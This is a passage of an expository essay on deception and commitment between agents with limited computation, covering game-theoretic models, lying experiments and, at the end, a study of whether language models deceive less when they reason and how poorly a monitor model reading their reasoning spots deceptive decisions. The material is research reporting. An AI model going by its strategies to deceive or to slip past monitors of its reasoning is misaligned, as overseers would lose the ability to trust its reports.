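Suppose the delay is one minute. The first driver registers a commitment to go straight, and a second later the other driver does the same before seeing the first commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, the second driver can submit the decision "withdraw if the first driver keeps going straight". The first driver keeps the commitment, the second swerves, and they get 10 and −10 instead of −100 each. A further rule lets the earlier decision depend on a later offer if both agents allow it, so they can switch to a better agreement found during the delay.

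Under the protocol, the agent who registers first still tends to get its way. But hasty commitments are less dangerous, because the agents can race to register and then use the delay to find out whether their commitments clash. This helps most when the clash isn't obvious, as with the two definitions of fairness.

The second driver could still refuse to withdraw, hoping the first will be too frightened to go on. Agents could also get around the delay by handing their decision to a trusted go-between, who would make it credible before the minute ended.

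The hardest problem is commitments made outside the system. A driver who can still throw out a real steering wheel doesn't need to register a commitment, and neither does an AI system that can rewrite its own code. The protocol therefore needs a registry that agents find easier to use or more convincing than the alternatives, and perhaps penalties for committing elsewhere. The protocol doesn't help agents that know each other only through simulation, because they have no common registry or clock to show who committed first.

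## Deceiving an opponent with limited computation

A deceiver acts or speaks so that another agent forms a false belief that benefits the deceiver. This differs from commitment in a game of chicken, where a driver who throws out the steering wheel wants the other driver to know about it. In standard equilibrium theory, each player correctly anticipates the others' strategies, so nobody can be fooled on average. Deception therefore depends on some limit in the victim.

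An agent can deceive by lying or by concealment. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as stating something one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. Concealment hides a truth without stating a falsehood. In the experiments in *Deceptive Communication*, people preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially when they could tell part of the truth. An agent can also be unpredictable without deceiving anyone, for example by tossing a fair coin before each move, which leaves no pattern to hide.

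An agent can also benefit from better computation without deceiving anyone. In *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022) simulated flying robots that had to swap places without colliding. The robot that computed the best plans flew almost straight while the others moved aside, even though every robot knew how capable the others were.

### Sequences that look random

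In repeated heads or tails, the guesser wins 1 from the hider if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A hider who tosses a fair coin each time breaks even on average against any guesser.

Randomizing may reduce a player's utility, however. Halpern and Pass consider rock-paper-scissors between programs that lose 1 extra unit of utility if they choose at random. This game has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and avoids the penalty, so neither player would randomize. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them could gain by switching to a different move.

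A hider can instead follow a rule whose output only looks random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer sequence. Cryptographers require that no fast program can distinguish this sequence from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. An opponent with unlimited time could predict the sequence by trying every seed, but for a 128-bit seed this would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion seeds a second. The sequence is therefore effectively random to an opponent with limited computation. A guesser who thinks the moves are coin tosses has a false belief, because the hider is concealing a rule.

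Neyman proves a related result for players that are finite automata. A hider can repeat one fixed cycle of n moves, without randomizing, and stay close to breaking even against every guesser with m states, provided that m log m is small compared with n. Neyman proves this by counting the possible guessers, of which there are at most about m^(Km) for some constant K. The chance that a random cycle loses badly to any particular guesser shrinks exponentially as the cycle gets longer. For a long enough cycle, these chances add up to less than 1, so at least one cycle must be safe against all the guessers, though the proof doesn't identify it. A guesser with n states could store the cycle and win every round.

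### Ben-Porath's theorem

A hider facing a larger machine can choose a cycle at random before the game and then repeat it. Ben-Porath worked out how much larger the guesser must be to overcome this. Let the hider have n states and the guesser m(n). In the long run:

- If log m(n)/n approaches 0 as n grows, the hider can keep its average loss close to 0.
- If m(n) is at least e^(Kn) for some constant K above ln 2 (about 0.69), the guesser can win almost every round.

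Having more states than the hider is almost useless to the guesser if its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the hider's. Suppose the hider has 1,000 states and repeats a cycle of 1,000 moves, each chosen by a coin toss. From any given starting state, the guesser's chance of matching at least 600 of those moves is about one in 7 billion. The guesser can learn during each pass through the cycle, but it carries only its current state into the next. A guesser with a million states therefore has at most a million ways to begin a pass, and the chance that any of them would match at least 600 moves is at most about one in 7,000. So the hider will almost certainly keep a guesser 1,000 times its size from matching its moves in 60% of rounds, however long they play.

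An exponentially larger guesser can win by trial and error:

1. It stores a long list of random guesses, each predicting the hider's next n moves.
2. It plays according to the first guess until a prediction fails, then goes on to the next guess.
3. If all n predictions in a guess succeed, the hider must have returned to an earlier state, because it has only n. The guesser picks a random point in the guess and repeats its moves from there.
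4. If it has picked the right point, both machines are in a loop, and the guesser wins every round from then on.

Each guess works with probability at least 1/(n × 2ⁿ). Against a 10-state hider, this is one in 10,240, so a guesser with 51,200 guesses has a better than 99% chance of success. At 10 states per guess, it needs 512,000 states. Against a 1,000-state hider, it would need more than 10³⁰⁰ guesses. The guesser also needs time to try its guesses, so a hider is even safer in a short game.

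### The feint before D-Day

Concealment leaves an opponent uninformed, while a false signal gives the opponent something to believe. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, asks why such signals work between enemies. His example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies could attack Calais or Normandy, and Calais was the better prize if undefended. Suppose these are the Allies' gains, which are also the Germans' losses:

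| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1 | 2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | −1 |

Before choosing, the Allies can send a message about their plans. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind the sender. Between fully rational enemies, cheap talk can't convey any information. If a message revealed something about the attack, the Germans would use it to reduce their losses and therefore the Allies' gains, so the Allies would do better to send a message that revealed nothing. In equilibrium the Germans ignore the message and defend Calais 60% of the time, the Allies attack it 40% of the time, and the Allies gain 0.2 on average.

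In fact the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans concentrated too much of their defense at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. The real history was much more complicated, as Crawford (2019) acknowledges in the lecture *Deceived while Rational?*

Crawford explains deception through level-k thinking, in which many people reason only a few steps about each other. They start from the literal meaning of a message, which the simplest receiver believes. A sender who expects to be believed lies. A receiver who expects a lie assumes the opposite of the message, and a sender who expects this tells the truth. Each player responds correctly to an opponent who reasons one step less, but doesn't consider that the opponent may reason further.

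The model also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each kind of player is. If there are enough of them, messages have no effect, as in the standard theory. But if most players are simpler, a sophisticated sender can exploit simple receivers' mistakes.

Suppose half of all receivers believe any message and the other half are sophisticated. Simple senders always attack Calais, because each thinks it knows which message will leave Calais undefended. A sophisticated receiver should therefore defend Calais after either message if enough senders are simple. With these payoffs, this requires more than 40% of those who signal "Calais" to be simple. A sophisticated sender who signals "Calais" and attacks Normandy then gains 1 for certain. Signaling "Normandy" and attacking Calais would gain 2 against believers but lose 1 against sophisticated receivers, for an average of 0.5.

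This explains why the Allies might feint at Calais even though an undefended Calais was the better target. A sophisticated receiver can know about the trick and still lose to it, because defending Calais is the best policy against senders as a whole but fails against the sophisticated ones. But if more than two-thirds of receivers believed every message, the sender in this example would do better to attack Calais.

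A true message can deceive too. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught.

Crawford's lecture describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) that tested reasoning of this kind. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and a receiver then chose a number. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, while senders wanted them to choose a number higher by 0, 1 or 2. When the gap was 2, receivers should have ignored the messages and chosen 3. But the senders' exaggerated messages still revealed something about the true number, and receivers believed them too much. Many choices matched one, two or three steps of reasoning. For example, a one-step sender who saw a 1 would say 3.

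The results are good evidence that people can be too trusting even when they know the sender's interests differ from theirs. They apply best to unfamiliar situations, because people who play the same game often enough can learn to play the equilibrium.

### Judging others by averages

In *Towards a Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) show that people with plenty of experience can still be deceived if they remember only averages. One of their examples is the belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose half of all people are honest and always look others in the eye. The rest are manipulative and do so only when it could benefit them, which is in 20% of encounters. Someone who knows these averages would calculate that a person who makes eye contact is honest with probability

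0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 83%.

But in the encounters where manipulators stand to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so the true probability that someone is honest is still 50%. If the victim trusts anyone who seems at least 70% likely to be honest, the deception works as long as these encounters make up at most about 43% of the total.

A two-round game shows how a deceiver can build a false reputation. These are the first player's gains in each round, which are the second player's losses:

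| | Second player chooses L | Second player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses U** | 5 | 3 |
| **First player chooses D** | 0 | 7 |
| **First player chooses B** | 5.5 | 0 |

Between fully rational players, the first gains about 7.78 over the two rounds. Now suppose the first player is equally likely to be simple or rational. The simple type always chooses U. The rational type chooses U in the first round and D in the second. The second player has learned from past games that the simple type always chooses U and that the rational type chooses U half the time, but hasn't kept separate records for each round. The game goes as follows:

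1. The second player expects U with probability ¾. Choosing L should lose 3.75 on average and R should lose 4, so the second player chooses L. Both types choose U and gain 5.
2. By the second player's averages, U is twice as likely from the simple type. The second player now thinks the first is simple with probability ⅔, and expects U again with probability ⅚.
3. Choosing R now seems to lose about 3.67 and L about 4.17, so the second player chooses R.
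4. The rational type chooses D and gains 7, for a total of 12. The simple type gains 3, for a total of 8.

The rational type could have gained 5.5 in the first round by choosing B, so it gives up 0.5 to appear simple. The second player loses 10 on average instead of 7.78. Everything the second player has learned is true, and its updating follows the laws of probability, but it mistakenly treats U in the first round as evidence when both types always choose it. A second player who kept separate records would choose L in the second round, and the rational type would gain nothing from D.

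Ettinger and Jehiel connect their model with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and overlook their situation. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, some people made up difficult quiz questions for others to answer. The answerers consistently rated themselves below the questioners, even though the questioners had drawn on their own specialized knowledge. The result supports the idea that people neglect the situation, but not the model's more specific assumption that they learn correct averages. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) presents a later version of the theory and applies it to bargaining.

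One objection is that victims should notice they are losing more than they expected. In the example, the second player expects to lose less than 4 in each round but loses 5 on average. Jehiel (2026) replies in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that complex environments contain too many situations for people to collect enough evidence to correct every mistake. This reply is more convincing for someone who meets many kinds of opponent than for someone who repeatedly plays the same two-round game.

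### Noticing a trick without understanding it

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) base a defense against deception on this objection. Their agents differ in how deeply they reason about each other's beliefs. An agent can model only opponents at levels below its own, so it can't work out what a deeper reasoner is doing. But it can notice that its opponent's behavior is improbable, or that the agent itself is earning less than it should.

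They tested this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver considers only two kinds of sender. A greedy sender starts low but offers more after a refusal, so the receiver should hold out at first. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, whatever the receiver does, so the receiver should accept everything.

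A deeper sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It begins with a fairly high offer, which a greedy sender would almost never make. Once the receiver concludes that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other. In the simulations, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

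A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, but some totals are much less likely than others. Suppose the deceiver offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times, for a total of 1.6. Twelve random offers total 6 on average, and the chance of a total as low as 1.6 is about one in 100,000. The receiver doesn't notice how unlikely the total is because it only compares the two kinds of sender it knows about and picks the likelier one, even if neither fits well.

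The defense adds two checks for each kind of sender the receiver can model:

- **Typical behavior:** the receiver simulates that kind of sender and compares the results with the actual offers. One version uses gzip, a program for compressing files, because repetitive offers compress much more than random ones.
- **Expected reward:** the receiver checks whether its total earnings fall within the range that this kind of sender would produce.

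If every kind of sender the receiver can model has failed a check, the receiver concludes that it is facing something else and refuses all further offers. In a zero-sum game, where refusing to cooperate is no threat, it instead plays the strategy that limits its worst possible loss.

The deceiver can simulate the receiver, so it knows about these checks and can try to pass them, but to do so it has to make more varied and more generous offers. The defense therefore works mainly by deterrence, and it narrows the gap between the two players' earnings even though the receiver never understands the trick.

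### The cost of suspicion

Stricter checks restrict a deceiver more but cause more false alarms. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, with 50 simulations of each. Under the strictest settings, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver, refused its offers and earned less. A receiver that raised a false alarm after four rounds would forfeit eight offers worth 4 units on average.

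Whether a defense against deception is worth the risk depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose the defense raises a receiver's earnings against a deceiver from 1.6 to 4, but has a 10% chance with each honest partner of raising a false alarm, which loses the receiver 4 units. The defense then gains 2.4 against each deceiver and loses 0.4 on average against each honest partner, so it is worthwhile only if more than one partner in seven is a deceiver.

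Strict checks can also prevent deals that would have benefited both sides. One of the simulated deceivers gained nothing unless it kept more than half the money. It made deals with the receiver only under the loosest settings, because stricter ones would have required it to offer too much. Permanent refusal also punishes accidents as harshly as the grim strategy does. Alon and colleagues suggest that a warning might be enough if the players could communicate.

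Suspicion can also make honest signals useless. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated buyers who hid what they wanted in order to get a lower price, for example by showing interest in an item they didn't want. Sellers who reasoned deeply enough to suspect the deception learned to reinterpret the buyers' behavior or ignore it.

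Agents can also go wrong by reasoning too deeply. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overcautious agents mistook a sincere partner's behavior for a malicious trick and did worse as a result. The paper proposes that human paranoia may likewise come from applying too much strategic reasoning to sincere behavior, rather than from an inability to understand other people.

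## Whether lying takes more thought than telling the truth

Limited computation makes agents easier to deceive, but it can also make them worse at deceiving others. An honest witness who has to say where they were last night only needs to remember. A liar has more to do, as Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues explain in *Lying Takes Time* (2017). The liar has to:

- recall the truth and keep it in mind, without letting it slip out
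- invent an alternative
- avoid contradicting either their own earlier answers or what the listener already knows
- watch their own behavior, and the listener's, for anything that might give them away

Liars find it harder to stay consistent as the questions continue. True answers all describe the same events, so they can't contradict each other, but each false answer limits what the liar can say next. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers, and the liar needs one that passes every check the listener might make. In 1990 Morton Kamien and Eitan Zemel connected this problem with Stephen Cook's theorem that deciding whether any set of yes-or-no answers meets a given list of conditions is NP-hard, as is designing a toolbox of heuristics. NP-hardness again concerns the worst cases, and many everyday lies have to meet very few conditions.

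Lying doesn't always take more effort than telling the truth. Suchotzki and colleagues describe a theory in which a lie gets easier with rehearsal and harder when the truth comes to mind very readily. Some researchers think telling the truth can occasionally be harder than lying.

### Rules that trap a liar

A listener who can't check any of the facts may still be able to make use of the liar's limits. In the model of Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, a listener announces rules that a speaker's answers must meet. A fully rational speaker could always find answers that pass. The speaker in the model starts from the truth and follows a simpler procedure:

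1. If your true answers pass, give them.
2. If they don't, find a rule that they break and change the answer which that rule says is wrong. (You can apply several broken rules at once.) If the new answers pass, give them.
3. If they don't, go back to the truth and try another broken rule.
4. If nothing works, tell the truth.

Suppose an employer wants people who have the same attitude to three scenarios. One possible rule is "your second and third answers must match your first". Only three yeses or three noes will pass, but applicants with mixed attitudes can see from the rule exactly how to lie.

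The employer can do better by arranging the scenarios in a circle, so that scenario 1 follows scenario 3. The new rule is that if two neighboring answers differ, the next answer round the circle must match the later of the two. Again, only three yeses or three noes will pass. But consider someone whose true answers are yes, no, no. Answer 3 is no and answer 1 is yes, so answer 2 must be yes. Correcting it gives yes, yes, no, which also fails, because answers 2 and 3 now differ and answer 1 must therefore be no. Further corrections lead to:

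yes, no, no → yes, yes, no → no, yes, no → no, yes, yes → no, no, yes → yes, no, yes → yes, no, no.

Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies". A speaker caught in it could keep correcting their answers forever without passing, whereas people with consistent attitudes pass by telling the truth. The circle traps only speakers who consider one rule at a time. Anyone who noticed that three identical answers always pass would pass immediately.

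Glazer and Rubinstein also work out when such a trap is possible. Two sets of answers are neighbors if they differ in just one answer. The listener can accept every deserving speaker's true answers and stop everyone else exactly when each connected group of undeserving answers contains a loop. With three or more questions, the listener can always do this if there are fewer acceptable sets of answers than questions.

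However, some goals are impossible. Suppose the employer wants people who think that exactly one of three solutions to a dilemma is appropriate. A rule that rejects "none of them" has to require the speaker to approve one, which is an answer the employer wants to accept.

### Deserving speakers who have to lie

Sometimes the listener can identify the right people only by making some of them lie. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, an employer wants candidates with consistent preferences between three plans, a, b and c. Each candidate compares the plans in pairs, and the answers must meet four rules:

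1. If you prefer a to b and b to c, you must prefer a to c.
2. If you prefer c to b and b to a, you must prefer c to a.
3. If you prefer a to both of the others, you must prefer c to b.
4. If you prefer c to both of the others, you must prefer a to b.

| Candidate | True preferences | Rule broken | Answers after correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | a over c, c over b, a over b | None | No change | Passes honestly |
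| Bob | a over b, b over c, a over c | 3 | a over c, c over b, a over b | Passes by lying |
| Carol | a over b, b over c, c over a | 1 | a over b, b over c, a over c | Fails, by rule 3 |

Bob's preferences are consistent, so the employer wants to accept him, but he has to lie to pass. If the employer accepted his true answers, Carol could pass by giving the same ones. The loop condition implies that no set of rules can accept the true answers of every candidate with consistent preferences and still keep out everyone like Carol. The result also depends on Carol giving up after one correction. If she applied rule 3 to her new answers, she would reach Bob's lie and pass.

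This example violates the revelation principle, a basic result in the standard theory. According to that principle, if a listener can achieve an outcome in equilibrium under some set of rules, the listener can also achieve it under rules that make it best for everyone to report their private information truthfully.

### Testing the rules on people

Glazer and Rubinstein tested their model online with people from more than 30 countries, all of whom had taken a course in game theory. Participants first said whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then saw six rules and had to say how they would answer the same questions if they very much wanted to enter a lottery and nobody could check their answers. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied the rules.

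| Participant's first answers | Number of people | Passed | Median time of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed already | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Failed, but one correction would lead to a pass | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Failed, and one correction would lead to another failure | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

Of the people in the middle row who passed, 68% gave the answers that the rules pointed to, which supports the idea that people build a lie by adjusting the truth. But more than a third of those whom the rules should have stopped also passed, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The rules slowed liars down more reliably than they stopped them, so a listener who uses such rules should probably also set a time limit.

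### Questions with a hidden purpose

A liar can use announced rules to construct false answers. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) considers a liar who doesn't know the rules but has noticed patterns in other people's successful answers. A level-0 liar notices if everyone who succeeded gave the same answer to a question. A level-1 liar also notices when the answer to one question determines the answer to another, and a level-2 liar also notices when two answers together determine a third. The liar then chooses at random from the sets of answers that fit these patterns.

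In their example, a listener wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the listener asked about each field directly, the accepted answers would be three yeses, or two yeses and a no. A level-1 liar would notice that, among the accepted answers, a no to one question always comes with a yes to the other two. Only the four accepted sets of answers fit this pattern, so the liar would always succeed.

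Instead, the listener could ask whether the scholar knows three books: *Sex and Reason*, which combines law and economics, *The Book Club Murder*, by a scholar of law and history, and *Which Road to the Past*, by an economic historian. Suppose scholars know a book exactly when they are interested in both of its fields. Someone interested in all three fields will say yes three times, and someone interested in two will say yes once. One answer no longer determines another, so a level-1 liar has to guess among all eight sets of answers. Four of them pass, so the liar succeeds half the time. Honest scholars find these questions as easy as the direct ones.

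The listener can reduce the liar's chance of passing to one in three by adding four questions, one for each kind of acceptable scholar, that only a scholar of that kind would answer with a yes. Saying yes to one of these settles every other answer, which gives four sets of answers, all acceptable. If the liar says no to all four, there are eight possible combinations of answers about the books, none acceptable. The liar can't tell which four of these 12 sets are acceptable.

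As the number of acceptable kinds of people grows, the chance that a liar of any fixed level passes the best questionnaire falls very quickly towards zero. With ten acceptable kinds of people and 20 well-chosen questions, a level-1 liar would pass at most about once in 100,000 attempts. But a badly chosen extra question can raise the liar's chances. A liar of a high enough level will always pass, and with four acceptable kinds of people, level 3 is enough for any questionnaire.

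The model also assumes that the liar never works out what the questions are for. A liar who knew what *Sex and Reason* was about could imagine being a scholar of law and economics and answer as that person would, without needing to notice patterns.

### When the whole truth costs too much

In these models, honest people can answer without effort, but Halpern and Pass give an example in which reporting everything truthfully requires too much communication. Suppose each of two players has a number with 100 binary digits, and the numbers are either identical or match in at most nine places. Each player earns 1 for correctly saying whether the numbers are identical, but earns nothing if they send more than ten digits.

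The players can send their first ten digits to a trusted go-between, who tells them whether the digits match. If the numbers differ, they differ in at least one of those ten digits, so the players always get the right answer. Sending only these digits is an equilibrium. Reporting all 100 digits would earn the players nothing, so full truthful reporting is never an equilibrium with any go-between.

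The revelation principle therefore fails here too, but for a different reason. Unlike Bob, who has to say something false, these players say only true things but leave most of the truth out. The example shows that an agent may withhold information merely because there is too much to send, with no intention to deceive. It is not evidence that lying takes less computation than honesty.

### How long people take to lie

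Psychologists have measured the effort of lying by timing people's answers. Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, in which a computer timed each person's lies and true answers. Lies took longer on average by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.17), even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The difference varied widely between studies. It was smaller, but still large, when participants were told to avoid detection. In a separate analysis of 17 studies, people could distort the measure with countermeasures.

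The results from interviews are very different. Two earlier meta-analyses found differences in response time of only 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that these studies often used stopwatches, timed only a few answers, and didn't ask people to respond as quickly as possible. Those methods could miss a small delay, so a listener in an ordinary conversation would probably not notice one either.

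Lying can even be faster than telling the truth. In one experiment, a security officer in a virtual-reality airport asked people yes-or-no questions about their belongings. Liars answered more quickly when lying than when telling the truth, while people with nothing to hide took equally long over all the questions. A traveler can predict what a security officer will ask and have a one-word lie ready, so they may do most of the thinking before the question comes.

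### Rolling dice under time pressure

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, predicted that people in a hurry would be less honest. They thought that people's first impulse in a tempting situation is to serve themselves, and that they need time to overcome it. If lying takes more thought, one might instead expect people in a hurry to be more honest.

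Students rolled a die under a cup with a small hole in the top, so that only they could see the result. A higher number meant more money. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5. In one experiment, students rolled three times and reported the first roll. In the other, they rolled only once. These were the average reports:

| | Under time pressure | No time limit |
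|---|---|---|
| Three rolls (20-second limit) | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| One roll (8-second limit) | 4.38 | 3.42 |

People showed no sign of lying when they rolled once with no time limit, but those who rolled three times lied even when they had plenty of time. Shalvi and colleagues suggest that seeing a higher number on a later roll, even one that doesn't count, makes it easier to justify reporting that number.

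As in the experiments on time pressure and cooperation, the researchers left out anyone who missed the deadline. Leaving them out matters less here, because only two people missed it in the one-roll experiment. Even if both had reported a 1, the hurried group's average would still have been about 4.2. The bigger weakness is that each group had only about 36 people, so the difference of 0.96 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.8.

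Two direct replications of the one-roll experiment, with 428 and 297 people, found that time pressure did not increase cheating. In the larger one, the data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one. That replication tested people in large groups, unlike the original, but the other used small groups and also found no increase.

### Who gets hurt

In 2019 Köbis and colleagues combined many experiments on intuition and honesty, and proposed that intuition's effect on lying depends on the victim. When a lie hurt only something abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more likely to lie. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.46, which would raise a 30% rate of lying to about 38%. When the lie hurt a specific person, encouraging intuition had no significant effect. The researchers suggested that an intuitive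 reluctance to harm others may cancel out the temptation to cheat.

*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt these averages. The literature shows signs of publication bias. Many of the experiments also tried to change how people thought by tiring them out or exposing them to suggestive words, and these methods have often failed in larger replications.

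They tested the idea with 764 people in China, who rolled three virtual dice on their phones and reported the first roll for up to 6 yuan. Half had 13 seconds for the whole task, and the other half had no limit. Some believed that they were sharing 7 yuan with another participant, who would get less if they reported more. The program recorded each roll, so the researchers knew who had cheated:

| | Under time pressure | No time limit |
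|---|---|---|
| Specific victim | 31% cheated | 29% cheated |
| No specific victim | 23% cheated | 20% cheated |

Time pressure did not significantly change cheating with either kind of victim. Among people with no time limit, having a specific victim increased cheating, although people who are reluctant to harm others would be expected to cheat less. Cheng and colleagues think this may be because sharing a fixed sum felt like a competition.

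The experiment is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. When there was no specific victim, the results were consistent with time pressure multiplying the odds of cheating by anything from 0.72 to 1.90, a range that includes the 1.46 from the 2019 analysis. The time pressure was also mild, since people without a limit took only 14 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the hurried group. And some participants may have guessed that the program was recording their rolls.

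### Deciding to lie and making up the lie

In 2013 Foerster and colleagues objected to the original dice study, partly because its finding that people lie more under time pressure seemed to contradict timed tests, in which people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. They had people report 12 rolls of an eight-sided die. In the first half of the experiment, people lied more when they reported a roll after a delay than when they reported it immediately.

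Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013), in *Honesty requires time*, replied that the delay involved rolling the die again, which could have interrupted people's thinking or drawn their attention to higher numbers. They accepted that lying on instruction takes extra effort. But people who lie on instruction gain nothing from it, whereas the dice players were tempted by money and could lie simply by naming a higher number.

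The two results are compatible because deciding whether to lie and making up the lie are separate steps. Suppose it takes 1 second to report the true number, 1.3 seconds to pick a higher one, and 5 seconds to feel tempted to lie and then decide against it. A person with 2 seconds will lie and a person with 10 will be honest, even though the lie takes longer than the truth. In a test that measures response times, the experimenter tells the person when to lie, so only the 0.3-second difference remains. If the lie were a complicated alibi that took a minute to invent, time pressure could instead force people to be honest.

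This explains how both results could occur, but only the finding that lies take longer has good support. The replications give little reason to think that time pressure makes people lie more, and Cheng and colleagues cite other experiments in which time pressure or a distracting task made people more honest.

### Language models that reason before they answer

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) tests whether language models become more honest when they reason. The models chose between honesty and deception in situations where honesty had a downside. When they had to answer immediately, they favored honesty about 80% of the time, though less often as the downside grew. They were significantly more likely to choose honesty when they reasoned first, and they generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. The pattern held across several model families.

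By contrast, Li and Shirado found that reasoning made several models much less cooperative. The two results don't conflict, because a model can keep all its points in a public goods game without deceiving anyone. But together they make it hard to claim that reasoning makes models either more or less selfish in general. Choosing a deceptive option also takes much less work than keeping up a false story through a long series of questions, so the test, like the dice experiments, examines the decision to lie and not the computation that a good lie requires.

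The researchers also tested whether the models' written reasoning revealed what they would decide. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict Gemma 27B's decisions from its reasoning, using samples split evenly between honest and deceptive decisions. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, even after reading nearly 1,000 words of reasoning. At these rates, about a third of its predictions of honesty would be wrong.
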